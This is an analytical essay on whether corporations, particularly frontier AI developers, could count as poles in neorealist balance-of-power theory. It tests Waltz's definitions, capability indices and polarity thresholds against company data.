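# Whether corporations can count as poles in balance-of-power theory

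## Poles, the balance of power and the place of companies

Balance-of-power theory in international relations is about how the strongest members of the world's political system respond to one another's strength. Its central claim is that when one of them grows strong enough to threaten the rest, the others tend to arm themselves or band together against it. Scholars who use the theory call these strongest members poles. They describe the world of a given period by how many poles it has, and the poles they count are states.

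Companies have always been hard to place in this scheme, and artificial intelligence has made placing them harder. A handful of firms train AI models that armed forces already use, and these firms have most of the skill needed to build such models. Could such a company ever count as a pole itself, or does its strength belong in the total for its home state, the country where it has its legal seat, main assets and leaders?

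### Anarchy, great powers and poles

In this field, anarchy means that no authority stands above the members of the international system. It does not mean chaos, since trade goes on, states keep most of their treaties, and decades can pass without a major war. But a country facing invasion has no police to call. It can appeal to the United Nations, but the UN has no standing army and depends on troops that its members choose to lend. Each state therefore has to see to its own safety, a condition scholars call self-help. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz concluded from this, in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), that no state can be sure today's friend will not be an enemy tomorrow.

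A great power is a state in the top rank by capabilities, meaning resources such as population, territory, economy and armed force. Scholars disagree about how to weigh these, and some look almost entirely at armed force. A pole is one of the few actors whose capabilities place it in the top rank of the international system. In practice, the great powers and the poles have been the same states, but defining a pole as an "actor" rather than a "state" leaves open whether a company could be one.

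Polarity is the number of poles in an international system. A system with three or more is multipolar, as Europe was just before the First World War, when Britain, France, Germany, Russia and Austria-Hungary all ranked as great powers. One with two poles is bipolar, and the standard example is the Cold War between the United States and the Soviet Union. One with a single pole is unipolar, which is how most scholars describe the 1990s, after the Soviet collapse left the United States without a rival. Scholars disagree about the present count. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth still counted one pole in 2023, while Randall Schweller counts two in a 2026 book.

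An alliance does not merge its members into one pole. Europe in 1914 had two opposing alliances but was still multipolar, because each great power kept its own army and made its own decisions. Italy, for example, was allied to Germany and Austria-Hungary but stayed out when they went to war in 1914, and joined the other side the next year. The distinction between poles and alliances will matter for companies and their home states.

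### How states balance, and what neorealism explains

Suppose there are three states, A, B and C, each with a strength of 10. Over a decade, A builds factories and raises divisions until its strength reaches 16. B can match A by raising taxes, lengthening conscription and expanding its own arms industry, which is internal balancing. Or it can form an alliance with C, giving them a combined strength of 20 almost at once, which is external balancing. Internal balancing is slow and expensive, but B commands the forces it builds. An alliance is quick and cheap, but B has to rely on C to keep its promise. C might expect B to resist A anyway and leave B to resist alone. C might even join A for a share of the winnings, leaving B with a strength of 10 against their combined 26.

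If C disappears, B can rely only on its own efforts. If instead A reaches 40, B and C cannot match it even with a perfectly reliable alliance. Some scholars define unipolarity as a system in which the other powers cannot match the strongest one even by allying.

The number of poles affects how states protect themselves. Waltz argued that competition is more complicated with three or more great powers than with two, because uncertainty about relative strength multiplies and states cannot easily judge how well a coalition will hold together. If every power has to join one of two opposing camps, two powers can line up in only one way, three powers in three ways and five powers in fifteen.

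Waltz also founded neorealism, the version of balance-of-power theory he set out in his 1979 book *Theory of International Politics*. Neorealism tries to explain how states behave from two features of their surroundings, the absence of a world government and the distribution of capabilities. It is meant to explain broad patterns, such as why balances keep forming among states with very different governments, rather than individual government decisions.

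The Fashoda crisis of 1898 shows how balance-of-power theory explains events. British and French expeditions met at Fashoda on the upper Nile, and the two countries came close to war. Waltz, drawing on work by Christopher Layne, attributed the peaceful outcome to the presence of Germany rather than to both countries being democracies. In his view, neither could risk fighting the other while a third power might take advantage.

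Waltz also distinguished changes in world politics by how deep they go. In his view, new weapons, even nuclear ones, change how states defend themselves but do not end anarchy. A change in the number of great powers alters the structure within which all states compete, but Waltz still counted it as a change within the system. Only a change of the system itself would make the old theory inapplicable. AI in the hands of governments looks like the nuclear case, since it gives states a new and possibly enormous source of strength. A company as a pole is harder to classify. It might be one more great power within the existing system, or a sign that the system itself had changed.

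### The companies in question

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American, lead in December 2026. The independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked their best models in that order in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026), but the gaps are small. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, put the three within a few months of each other over the previous couple of years. Governments treat AI as strategic partly for economic reasons and, more directly, for military ones. Bradford (2026), in *How technology is reshaping the world order*, noted that growth increasingly depends on innovation and that national security relies on what technology firms build. AI can now find large numbers of weaknesses in important software, so defenders need AI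 to find and repair them first. Cotra expects every country's armed forces to end up depending on AI for protection against everyone else's. US forces have already used Anthropic's model Claude to support operations in Iran, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations. Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute in 2026, cites the Trump administration's restrictions on access to Fable 5, another Anthropic model, as a sign that the older picture of AI as a good for all humanity is giving way. AI has grown mainly on private money, unlike nuclear physics or the early internet. Segal compares more than $109 billion of US private investment in AI in 2024 with roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year.

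### Three questions that writers run together

Much of the writing on technology companies and world politics moves between three questions without distinguishing them: whether the definitions in balance-of-power theory allow a company to be a pole, whether any company is or has ever been one, and whether an AI company could become one.

We can tell whether definitions of a pole allow companies by reading the theorists and testing their reasons for counting states. The size of any company doesn't bear on the question. A definition might admit companies even if none had ever come near the top rank, just as the US constitution permits a president aged 35 though nobody that young has ever held the office. It might also exclude them, either for good reasons or only out of habit.

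To show that a company is or was a pole, someone has to measure it against the great powers of its day. The most promising candidates from the past are the chartered trading companies that kept armies, above all the English East India Company. The best-known claim about present-day companies comes from the political analyst Ian Bremmer (2021), who offered "technopolar" as an alternative to unipolar, bipolar and multipolar in *Big Tech's big challenge to the global order*, arguing that big technology companies are increasingly geopolitical actors themselves. Newman (2026), in *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, went further and denied that the nation-state is still the primary actor in great-power competition. Newman's evidence includes governments' reliance on private satellites and private AI, and the chipmaker Nvidia's market value, which falls between the yearly output of Germany and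 that of Japan. The Nvidia comparison is shaky because it sets a stock of wealth against a yearly flow.

Such evidence shows that companies matter in world politics, but it falls well short of showing that any of them is a pole. Belgium is a geopolitical actor too, and nobody counts it when working out whether the world is bipolar. Newman concedes that states have not become bystanders, and Bradford, who reports the talk of a technopolar world, describes the same firms as central assets for governments.

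The question about the future needs a forecast, and Cotra's essay states it most plainly. It argues that if AI comes to speed up AI research enormously, a lead of a few months could turn into a very large gap in capability. The leading company might then effectively hold decisive capability, meaning that no other actor, including its own government, could resist it. Cotra does not claim that any AI company rivals a great power now. Whether this argument is right is a separate question from whether any company has ever been a pole and whether the theory's definitions are too narrow.

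Segal calls the AI world bipolar, with the United States and China dominant, and in the same essay calls the leading AI laboratories powerful geopolitical actors "in their own right". These claims are consistent if an actor need not be a pole. Bremmer returned to the technopolar idea in 2025. *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* recounts how Elon Musk kept Ukraine online with Starlink satellites and later refused to extend coverage for an attack near Crimea, a refusal that the Pentagon could not reverse. Yet the essay ends with a world whose two poles are both countries, a United States where a few technology firms hold extraordinary influence over public policy and a China that keeps its firms under tight control. A company would add to the number of poles only if it stood beside the United States as a separate power, not if it steered American policy from the inside.

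Sceptics can also confuse the questions. Stephen Walt, a prominent realist at Harvard, advised betting on states over technology companies in an article excerpted in Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021). Part of Walt's evidence is that the number of independent states has grown steadily since 1945, because peoples still want the security and autonomy of their own state. That is a good reason to expect states to survive as a political form, but it is only weak evidence about how strong the strongest company could become, and it doesn't bear on whether a theorist should count a company that strong as a pole.

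### Two AI powers, several companies, or both

Most forecasts of AI politics treat countries as the main players. In *The Two Empires of AI*, Tugendhat and Ahlberg see power concentrating in two poles, the United States and China. Bego (2026), in a Chatham House paper, agrees that those two dominate but thinks a multipolar AI landscape may emerge as more countries develop their own capabilities. Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment offer four scenarios in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), where the middle powers are also countries. National shares of computing power make this focus on countries seem natural. According to Segal, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025, a measure of the computing power used to train and run AI models, and China had 15 percent.

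If companies count as poles, OpenAI overtaking Anthropic could be a shift between powers, but if only countries count, it doesn't affect the balance, because the capability is American either way. Counting companies also increases the number of possible line-ups. Two states can oppose each other in only one way, but adding the three leading American developers makes five poles, which can divide into two camps in fifteen ways. In one of these, Washington and Beijing stand together against all three firms. A forecaster who counts only countries would not consider that possibility, though it seems far-fetched in 2026.

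The choice also affects how to interpret past events. From late 2025 into 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the government labelled the company a supply chain risk, a label that according to Newman no American firm had received before. This was a dispute between a government and a supplier if Anthropic's capabilities are simply part of American power, but an early contest over who commands those capabilities if they are not.

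Whether companies count as poles matters to countries that buy AI from abroad, because they need to know whose goodwill they depend on. The columnist Ross Douthat, in The Straits Times' *American AI dominance is going to create new issues for sovereignty* (2026), expects that if whole economies come to run on models made and regulated in America, the US government will control the on-off switch. Segal raises the possibility that the companies themselves could cut weaker states off, for instance in a dispute over taxes or content moderation. Governments worried about US control should negotiate with Washington, and those worried about being cut off by the companies should also talk to them and perhaps pay for a second supplier.

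Counting both states and companies as poles risks counting the same resources twice, because private firms own much of the computing power in the American 75 percent. A forecaster who enters those firms as separate poles must first subtract their machines from the American total. That requires deciding, for each data centre and each model, whether the company or the government controls its use.

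## How neorealism decides what to count

Dividing data centres between a company and its government matters only if the theory could count the company. Chapters 5 and 6 of Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* explain in a few pages why neorealism counts states. Those pages are usually read strictly, though Waltz's own wording was more conditional. According to an essay published by E-International Relations, a website for scholars and students of the field, neorealism has effectively no place for multinational companies except as extensions of state power.

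### Counting the largest firms in a market

Ruggie (1983), in *Continuity and Transformation in the World Polity*, a review of Waltz's book, lists three components of a political structure. The first is the ordering principle, either anarchy or a hierarchy in which somebody has the authority to command the rest. The second is the division of functions, such as that between a parliament and a court. The third is the distribution of capabilities. All three presuppose a choice of units, the actors the theory uses to define the structure.

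Waltz granted that states have never been the only actors in world politics, but he defined a structure by its major actors alone, as an economist defines a market by its main firms. If three carmakers sell 90% of cars and forty workshops share the rest, the economist calls the market an oligopoly. One of the workshops may have the best engineers in the industry, but the behavior of the three big firms explains most of what happens to prices.

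Critics in the 1970s thought this approach out of date because multinational companies were hard to regulate and governments no longer seemed to control what crossed their borders. Waltz found the complaint ironic when it came from economists, because they define markets by firms even though firms buy one another up, seldom control their markets and face constant government interference. If porous boundaries and outside pressure don't disqualify firms as the units of a market, they can't disqualify states as the units of international politics.

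The market analogy selects actors by size, so on its own it gives no reason to prefer states to any other kind of actor. Elsewhere in chapter 5, Waltz wrote that the primary political units of an era define its international structure, and gave city states, empires and nations as examples. So the kind of unit can change from one period to the next, though all three of his examples governed territory.

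Waltz himself pointed out a difference between markets and world politics that gives a better reason for leaving out ordinary companies. Firms fend for themselves only within limits that governments set. Ford can ruin a rival by selling better cars, but it can't attack the rival's factory, and if a supplier breaks a contract, Ford goes to court. Waltz added in chapter 6 that under an effective government, public agencies deal with private violence, so citizens need not prepare to defend themselves. The same agencies protect companies, so Ford operates inside a hierarchy however many cars it sells.

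The analogy also extends further than Waltz took it. Audi sells more cars than Mazda, but an analyst counting independent carmakers would include Mazda and leave out Audi, because Volkswagen owns Audi and can overrule its managers. Listing both Audi and Volkswagen would count the same cars twice. Toyota owns about 5 percent of Mazda, which gives it some influence but not control. A company's relation to its home state could resemble Audi's relation to Volkswagen or Mazda's to Toyota.

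### Who rewrites the rules

Waltz's main evidence that states were the major actors was that they set the terms for everyone else. Governments may leave companies alone for decades and let informal rules develop, but in a crisis they rewrite those rules. He was struck by how well even weak states could obstruct strong corporations. Venezuela, for example, was not a great power, but in 1976, three years before the book appeared, it nationalised its oil industry and took over Shell's operations there.

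Ruggie thought the choice of states followed from Waltz's premises even without such evidence, because if no central authority exists, the actors that hold the means of force are the major units. Even on this reading, though, who holds those means depends on the period, since private armies have existed before and could exist again.

Waltz also observed that few states die, while many firms do. He compared the United States, the Soviet Union, France, Egypt, Thailand and Uganda with Ford, IBM, Shell, Unilever and the Canadian tractor maker Massey-Ferguson, and bet that the states were more likely to be around in a hundred years, "perhaps even" Uganda, where a Tanzanian invasion overthrew the dictator Idi Amin in the year the book came out.

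The bet runs until 2079 and is not quite half over. Five of the six states and four of the five firms survive. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and *The Security Dilemma and Ethnic Conflict* (Posen 1993) lists it with Yugoslavia as a place where the sovereign had disappeared. Massey-Ferguson renamed itself Varity in 1986 after years of heavy losses and sold its tractor business to the American company AGCO in 1994. Larger firms later absorbed what remained of Varity. A lenient judge could count either loser as a survivor, since Russia kept the Soviet seat on the UN Security Council and AGCO still sells Massey Ferguson tractors. Russia has the better claim because, unlike a tractor brand, it makes its own decisions.

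The states and companies on Waltz's list have survived at nearly the same rate, though eleven names are too few to prove much. His general claim that companies die more often than states is much safer than his bet on this list, because the companies he chose were giants and most firms are small. Survival is also a poor guide to rank. Thailand has outlasted Austria-Hungary and the Soviet Union without ever being a great power, and the Soviet Union, the only state on the list to vanish, was one of the two poles in 1979. A company could therefore count as a pole without lasting a century, if it were strong enough while it existed.

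### The condition attached to leaving companies out

Waltz said fairly clearly what would overturn the choice of states as the units to count. The economist Charles Kindleberger had written in 1969 that the nation-state was just about finished as an economic unit. Waltz replied that if this were right, theorists would have to redefine the structure of international politics, because a state's economic capabilities cannot be separated from its other ones. He wrote on page 95 that a theory denying the central role of states would become necessary only if nonstate actors came to rival or surpass the great powers, and "not just a few of the minor ones". He saw no sign of that in 1979.

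This standard is high, but companies could in principle meet it. It also rules out some popular evidence, such as a company having more revenue than Portugal's government. That company would have caught up only with a minor state, which Waltz had already allowed for.

Page 95 is less clear about whether the theory stops applying once a company meets the standard or theorists simply add the company to the count. A sentence on page 121 supports adding it. Waltz wrote there that balance-of-power politics requires only an anarchic order and units that wish to survive. If he deliberately chose "units" over "states", the theory would also cover a company with nobody above it, which would arm, look for allies and provoke others to do the same.

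The objection to that reading is that Waltz had introduced balance-of-power theory three pages earlier as resting on assumptions about states, and he never discussed a company in that position. Still, the two passages are consistent if they concern different situations. On page 95 he was answering scholars who thought that companies and other cross-border bodies were dissolving the whole state system. Such a change might well require a new theory. A single company joining the great powers as another self-reliant competitor would be a smaller change, and the requirements on page 121 seem enough to cover it.

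Waltz gave this reading some indirect support in 2000, while arguing that the spread of democracy would not end power politics. He wrote that changes inside states, however widespread, do not transform the structure of international politics. By the same reasoning, it should make little difference whether a unit answers to voters, a ruling party or shareholders. A critic could answer that statehood is a condition for being included in the theory, not just an internal feature like democracy. The critic would then need to argue why only states qualify, and the obvious basis for that argument is Waltz's claim that states are "like units".

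### Like units and the medieval papacy

Waltz called states like units because they all face the same tasks: making and enforcing laws, raising revenue, and defending themselves. Costa Rica and the Soviet Union differed enormously in how well they could perform these tasks, but that is a difference in capability, not function. Ford doesn't legislate, tax or keep an army, so it seems to be the wrong kind of unit to count as a pole.

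Waltz's explanation for the likeness between states starts from anarchy. Nobody in an anarchic system assigns tasks or guarantees that a partner will deliver. If a state stopped making weapons because its neighbour made them more cheaply, it would depend on that neighbour for its defence, so each state tries to do most things for itself. Competition then makes states more alike. When one finds a better way to arm or organise, the others copy it or "fall by the wayside". States therefore differ mainly in strength, so Waltz dropped the division of functions from his description of international structure.

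In this argument, living under anarchy makes units alike, and they need not be alike beforehand to count. A company that lost its government's protection would face the same pressure. It would have to find guards, secure its own energy supply and raise money without courts to enforce its contracts, or fail. Ford can specialise in cars because others provide these things.

In chapter 5, Waltz wrote that international bodies able to act effectively either acquire some of the attributes and capabilities of states or turn out to need the consent of the main states. His example of the first kind was the medieval papacy in the time of Innocent III, pope from 1198 to 1216. Innocent restored papal rule over lands in central Italy and taxed the clergy to pay for a crusade. In 1213 King John of England surrendered his kingdom to him and received it back as a papal vassal, in return for a yearly payment.

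Innocent's control over armed force was much weaker. He called the Fourth Crusade but could not direct it. The crusaders captured the Christian city of Zara in 1202 although he had forbidden it, and sacked Constantinople two years later.

Secular rulers nonetheless balanced against the papacy. Ruggie, drawing on the historian Joseph Strayer, notes that papal claims to supremacy over kings provoked this balancing and helped produce the idea of the state. This is better evidence for a corporate pole than anything in the market analogy, because the rulers were balancing against a body that did not originate as a state. It doesn't show that the papacy was a pole, which would require comparing its strength with that of the leading kingdoms.

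If every organisation that grows strong enough takes on features of a state, a defender of the usual reading can always say that a new pole is really a state. "Only states are poles" would then be true by definition and useless for forecasting. It seems better to ask which of its original features the organisation keeps. The papacy governed land but still chose its leader in its own way and claimed a religious purpose, and the English East India Company still had shareholders when it ruled much of India. A company that became a pole would remain a company in that sense, with owners, directors and something to sell.

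### The medieval objection

Ruggie used the Middle Ages to attack neorealism. Waltz accepted that medieval Europe was an anarchy, but its units differed greatly from one another. Strayer imagined a king of France sending letters on the same day to the count of Flanders, an independent and unruly vassal; the count of Luxembourg, a prince of the Holy Roman Empire who also drew a regular pension from the French king; and the king of Sicily, a sovereign ruler and member of the French royal house. Cities, commercial leagues, associations of trades and even universities were also legitimate political actors for some purposes, and could receive the right to send ambassadors.

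Modern Europe differs from medieval Europe in more than the distribution of strength, so Waltz's two remaining components cannot describe the change. Ruggie traced the problem to the word "differentiation". Waltz took it to mean how units differ, when it should mean the principle that separates them. Medieval rights of government overlapped. A fief combined property that carried obligations with private authority over the people who lived there. Under modern sovereignty, each state has exclusive jurisdiction over its territory, and public authority has absorbed private authority. Property became exclusive in the same period.

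The modern company depends on this separation between owning and governing. A company that governed people or fought its own wars would bring back private authority, and the depth of the change would depend on how it did so. If it ruled a territory and excluded every other authority, it would be one more sovereign with an unusual constitution. If instead it supplied AI to the police, courts and armed forces of thirty countries and could withdraw the service at will, while their governments continued to do everything else, authority would overlap roughly as it did in medieval Europe, and counting the company as one more pole would miss most of the change.

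Buzan, Jones and Little (1993) addressed the same weakness in *The Logic of Anarchy*, a book-length response to Waltz. They wanted to restore the division of functions to the theory of anarchic systems, so that units with different functions could coexist without a common superior. Buzan and Albert (2010), in *Differentiation*, considered such repairs too narrow because Waltz and his critics had looked only at political functions. Sociologists apply the term "differentiation" to whole fields of activity, such as law, science, religion and the economy. This wider view gives companies a more prominent place in world politics without making them poles. It also casts some doubt on a single ranking, since a company might lead in one field and a state in another.

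A further objection concerns what great powers do. Donnelly (2023), in *Functional Differentiation and Distribution of Capabilities*, points out that states clearly perform different functions from nonstate actors, and that great powers have managerial tasks that lesser powers don't. Waltz similarly said that the fewer great powers there are, the more likely they are to act for the sake of the system. If managing the system is part of being a great power, a company would have to help settle disputes between others as well as be strong. But Waltz's definition of polarity includes no such duty. Counting poles by capability keeps the definition simple, and some great powers have managed very little.

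### How neorealists reply

Buzan and Albert recount that Waltz still confined the division of functions to hierarchies in writings of 1986 and 2004. Limiting the theory to the modern period would remove the problem of medieval Europe, but it would be a major concession, because Waltz had claimed that the same patterns recur wherever there is anarchy.

Neorealists can also say that the theory is about war and peace among great powers and was never meant to explain companies. The essay in E-International Relations makes this argument, citing the political scientist Charles Glaser, and does not treat the limited scope as a weakness. The argument works well as a defence of leaving out Unilever. It is less useful for deciding whether a company has become a great power, because a company that had would fall within the theory's subject. The same essay recommends neoclassical realism, a younger branch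 that looks inside states, as the best framework for studying multinationals. Neoclassical realism treats them as pressure groups that shape a government's foreign policy, so they can influence a pole but are not counted as poles themselves.

The papacy suggests a stronger reply than either of these. Medieval units were unlike one another and still balanced, which weakens Waltz's claim that anarchy makes units alike but leaves his two requirements for balancing intact. The case for corporate poles depends only on those requirements. Duck of Minerva's *After Anarchy?* (2025) describes three concepts that scholars have proposed over the past decade as new foundations for the field: hierarchy, heterarchy (roughly, several rankings that hold at once) and multiplicity (the coexistence of many societies). None has yet replaced anarchy, so Waltz's text remains the natural one to test a company against.

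### Realism without states

Posen extended the logic of anarchy to actors that were not states. He argued that when an empire collapses, the ethnic and religious groups inside it suddenly have to protect themselves, under what he called "emerging anarchy". They then face the security dilemma, in which the steps one group takes to make itself safer alarm its neighbours, whose reactions can leave it less safe than before. He applied this argument to the break-up of Yugoslavia and to relations between Russia and Ukraine.

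Unlike great powers, new groups have few heavy weapons, so even a small arms depot becomes worth fighting over. Much of their military strength comes from their cohesion, which lets them raise committed infantry. Cohesion helps in both defence and attack, so neighbours can't tell which a group intends. They judge by what they remember of the last conflict, often from oral history and the speeches of ambitious politicians, and tend to assume the worst. A settlement cut off among another people also gives its kin a reason to strike early, while they still can.

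This account does not require the competitors to be states. As Posen presents it, organisations compete for power as long as some of them care about surviving as independent entities, and many of the groups he discusses lacked most attributes of statehood. That supports reading "units" on page 121 broadly.

However, Posen's argument only partly supports counting a company as a pole. The groups he studied were becoming states. They were choosing leaders, setting up tax offices and organising police and armies, and he thought this extra burden made them more vulnerable. They were also in anarchy because the government above them had collapsed, whereas an American AI company would have to outgrow a working government unless the United States collapsed first.

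### Four conditions for a corporate pole

Waltz never wrote a test for companies. The four conditions below are this report's own, drawn from his text and the cases above. A company would have to meet all four at once.

To count as a pole, an actor must have no superior able to overrule it. This condition concerns ability rather than legal right. The count of Flanders, for example, had a lord who often could not make him obey. A strict reader could object that Waltz described anarchy in terms of who is entitled to command and who has to obey. But a purely legal test would exclude a company registered in Delaware without examining the facts, because such a company always has a legal superior. Waltz also thought that authority in international politics was always closely tied to the strength behind it.

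Survival must be one of a pole's aims. Waltz assumed that states seek survival because they cannot pursue any other goal without it. Companies are less predictable because their shareholders will often give up a firm's independence for a good enough price. Once the directors of an ordinary Delaware company decide to sell control for cash, the law generally requires them to look for the best offer. Directors of public benefit corporations, the legal form that Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen, have more freedom to weigh other interests. A company whose leaders could and would refuse any offer comes closest to Waltz's assumption. A company that is for sale might not behave as the theory predicts, even if it is extremely powerful.

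To count, the company must provide its own defence. It can have allies, since states rely on them too. A state can even do without an army, as Costa Rica has since 1948, though no great power has tried that. Posting guards at a data centre wouldn't be enough. If only the home state's forces could stop soldiers from seizing the building or cutting its power supply, the company would be under that state's protection, and it would be vulnerable if the home state sent the soldiers itself.

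Finally, a company's capabilities must put it in the top rank, measured against the great powers of its time. Waltz's list of what to measure begins with population and territory, where any present-day company would score close to zero. Enough strength of other kinds might also satisfy some of the other conditions, since a company that could hold off every government would have no effective superior and could defend itself. But meeting those conditions doesn't guarantee top rank, as Switzerland shows: it has no superior, seeks to survive and defends itself without allies, yet its capabilities are far below those of the great powers.

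## How poles are measured, and how a company would score

In *Theory of International Politics* (p. 131), Waltz says a state's rank depends on size of population and territory, resource endowment, economic capability, military strength, and political stability and competence. A state has to score well on all of them to reach the top. An analyst can't weigh its economy and its army separately, because a state that has to look after itself uses all its capabilities together. A navy, for example, needs steel, fuel, sailors and a treasury that can pay for them.

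A frontier AI developer scores badly on this list. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), fewer than half the population of Nauru, and employees, unlike a state's population, can resign. The company has no territory, and its premises are subject to the laws of the states they are in. An AI company may score best on political competence, although OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive in November 2023 and reinstated him within a week.

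Later realists have kept Waltz's rule. The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* (2023) recounts that Randall Schweller repeated it almost word for word in 2021 and added that states in the top rank need a "complete portfolio" of capabilities. It also quotes a stricter version, which it credits to Waltz but takes from a 2014 book by Nuno Monteiro, under which no state can be a great power if the strongest states vastly outmatch it in any one element. Under that version, lacking any one element disqualifies a candidate, and Anthropic lacks at least two.

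Waltz didn't think the ranking had to be exact, though other scholars wanted numerical measures. He observed that people have generally agreed on who the great powers of a period were, with some doubt about marginal cases.

### An average of six shares

The most widely used number is the Composite Index of National Capability, which the political scientist J. David Singer created in 1963 for the Correlates of War project, a long-running effort to collect data on states and their wars. Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* covers the years 1816 to 2022. For each state and year, the index takes the state's share of six world totals and averages them:

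score = (total population + urban population + iron and steel production + energy consumption + military personnel + military expenditure) ÷ 6

The index covers only states, but the same formula can be applied to a company. Suppose a firm accounted for 10 percent of the world's energy consumption and 10 percent of its military spending, and had no population, cities, steelworks or soldiers. Its score would be (0 + 0 + 0 + 10 + 0 + 10) ÷ 6, or 3.3 percent. Both 10 percent shares are enormous. For comparison, all the world's data centres together used about 1.5 percent of global electricity in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency, and electricity is only part of energy consumption.

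In 2007 China scored 19.9 percent, the United States 14.2, India 7.3, Japan 4.3 and Russia 3.9. Our imaginary firm would have come sixth with 3.3, ahead of Britain and France, which both have nuclear weapons. To match the American score through energy use and military spending alone, it would have needed about 43 percent of the world total in each. If its energy use and military spending had previously counted as American, counting them separately would have lowered the American score by 3.3 points.

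China's lead in 2007 casts doubt on the index, since most specialists at the time thought the United States had no equal. By 2012 the gap had widened, with China at roughly 22 percent and the United States at 14. Stimson points out that population and steel mattered a great deal to the mechanised armies of the last century but are much less useful for judging a modern, technologically advanced force. RAND, the American research institute, similarly criticises aggregate indicators in general, some of which ranked the Soviet Union and Iraq as significant powers before the Soviet Union collapsed from within and Iraq proved useless in war. RAND suggests also looking at a country's aptitude for innovation, its institutions and its knowledge base, because these affect whether it can produce effective military power.

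The composite index captures AI only through the electricity it uses and what armed forces spend on it. The Lowy Institute's newer Asia Power Index includes technology and alliances. The Lowy Institute's *China* (2026) gives China 73.6 points and puts it closer to the United States than at any time since the index began in 2018. A company would score points for technology, but the index also measures defence networks and diplomatic influence across Asia.

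Each of the six columns counts for a sixth of the score, so one column can distort the result badly. An early edition of the data listed Russia as having 15.2 million military personnel in 2000, when the correct figure was about 1 million. Correcting the error cut Russia's score from 11 percent to 5. The equal weighting also limits how high a specialized firm can score. A firm that produced all the world's steel and did nothing else would score 16.7 percent, the most that one column can contribute.

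### Where to draw the line

Deciding which states are poles also requires a threshold score. One approach that Stimson describes counts how many of the top states it takes to hold half of the system's total resources. The system is unipolar if it takes one state, bipolar if it takes two, and multipolar if it takes three or more. In 2007 the top five states together held 49.6 percent, so it took six to reach half, and the world was multipolar by this measure. Schweller's *Deadly Imbalances* (1998) proposed instead that a pole must have more than half the strength of the strongest state. In 2007 that was China, with 19.9 percent, so the threshold was just under 10 percent. The United States was above it and India was below it, so the same scores give a bipolar world under Schweller's rule, although most specialists called the world unipolar that year.

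Our firm, with 3.3 percent, would fail Schweller's test because it has about a third of the required share. Under the first approach, it would have counted as a great power only because its share, the sixth counted, carried the total past half.

Monteiro defined a great power by what it can do militarily rather than by a percentage. It must be able to defend itself in an all-out war against any other state, and to sustain military operations without help in at least one important region beyond its own, on a scale similar to the strongest state's. He called states that meet only the first requirement major powers. Even a company that could fully protect its own data centres would fall far short of the second requirement, because it could not fight a campaign on another continent.

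The debate over how closely a pole must match the strongest state intensified in 2023, after Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth defended American unipolarity in *Foreign Affairs*. They argued that poles must be roughly equal in power and that China was too far behind the United States to qualify. Shifrinson (2023), in *The Long Unipolar Moment?*, called this a strange way to count, since great powers have never been quantitative equals. Scholars count Austria-Hungary, imperial Japan and the Soviet Union as poles, though each was much weaker than the strongest state of its day. Japan had 3.5 percent of world manufacturing in 1937, a tenth of the American share, yet its navy crippled the US Pacific fleet four years later. Shifrinson's test is whether a state has enough resources, diplomatic reach and political skill to affect the other leading states' calculations in peacetime and to make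 a good showing against them in war.

I find Shifrinson's history more persuasive than the parity test, and it lowers the bar for everyone, companies included.

A technological lead also matters less in Shifrinson's view, because a country needs a sufficient quantity of "good enough" equipment. Austria-Hungary and Russia were backward by the standards of 1914, and the Soviet Union never caught up with American technology overall. Having the best AI model would be neither necessary nor sufficient for being a pole, while a diverse economy, a favourable location and nuclear weapons would all help.

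Anne-Marie Slaughter, a former State Department official, objected in the same exchange that Brooks and Wohlforth had counted only states and so ignored the European Union. Its economy was worth $17.8 trillion, against $19.4 trillion for China and $26.9 trillion for the United States, and its members' defence spending was in the same range as China's. If Slaughter is right that a pole need not be a state, companies could qualify in principle. But a company has hardly any of the things on Waltz's list. The EU has people, territory and armies, but 27 governments control them, whereas a single chief executive runs a company.

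Bilahari Kausikan, formerly Singapore's top diplomat, went further and argued that any state that controls an important international resource matters, whatever its size. His example was Singapore, which is a financial centre, port and oil-refining hub. By that standard, Nvidia and the leading AI developers matter a great deal. But Kausikan himself called it absurd to see Singapore as a global pole on the basis of its army or GDP. If controlling one important resource were enough to qualify as a pole, there would be dozens of poles and little point in counting them.

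### Company accounts and national accounts

Economic size is the one item on Waltz's list where companies seem to compete with countries, but most popular comparisons wrongly set a company's revenue against a country's GDP. Suppose a farmer sells wheat to a miller for $1, the miller sells flour to a baker for $2, and the baker sells the bread for $4. Their revenues add up to $7, but GDP includes only the $4 for the bread, because it counts each business's value added, meaning its sales minus what it bought from other businesses. Comparing Nvidia's revenue with a country's GDP therefore credits Nvidia with the work of the Taiwanese factories that make its chips.

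Market value, a stock and not a yearly flow, misleads even more: its national counterpart would be the price of a whole country.

Value added can also be calculated by adding a company's staff pay, operating profit and depreciation (the wearing out of its equipment). In the four quarters to 25 October 2026, NVIDIA had revenue of $361.8 billion and operating profit of $239.1 billion. Its operating expenses, which include most of its pay and some of its depreciation, were $32.0 billion. Its value added was therefore at least $239 billion, and about $271 billion if those expenses were all pay and depreciation.

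The company produces about as much in a year as Greece, although its market value falls between the yearly output of Germany and that of Japan. Its output is around 1 percent of the $26.9 trillion that Slaughter gave for US GDP in 2023, and a slightly smaller share of today's US GDP, which has passed $30 trillion.

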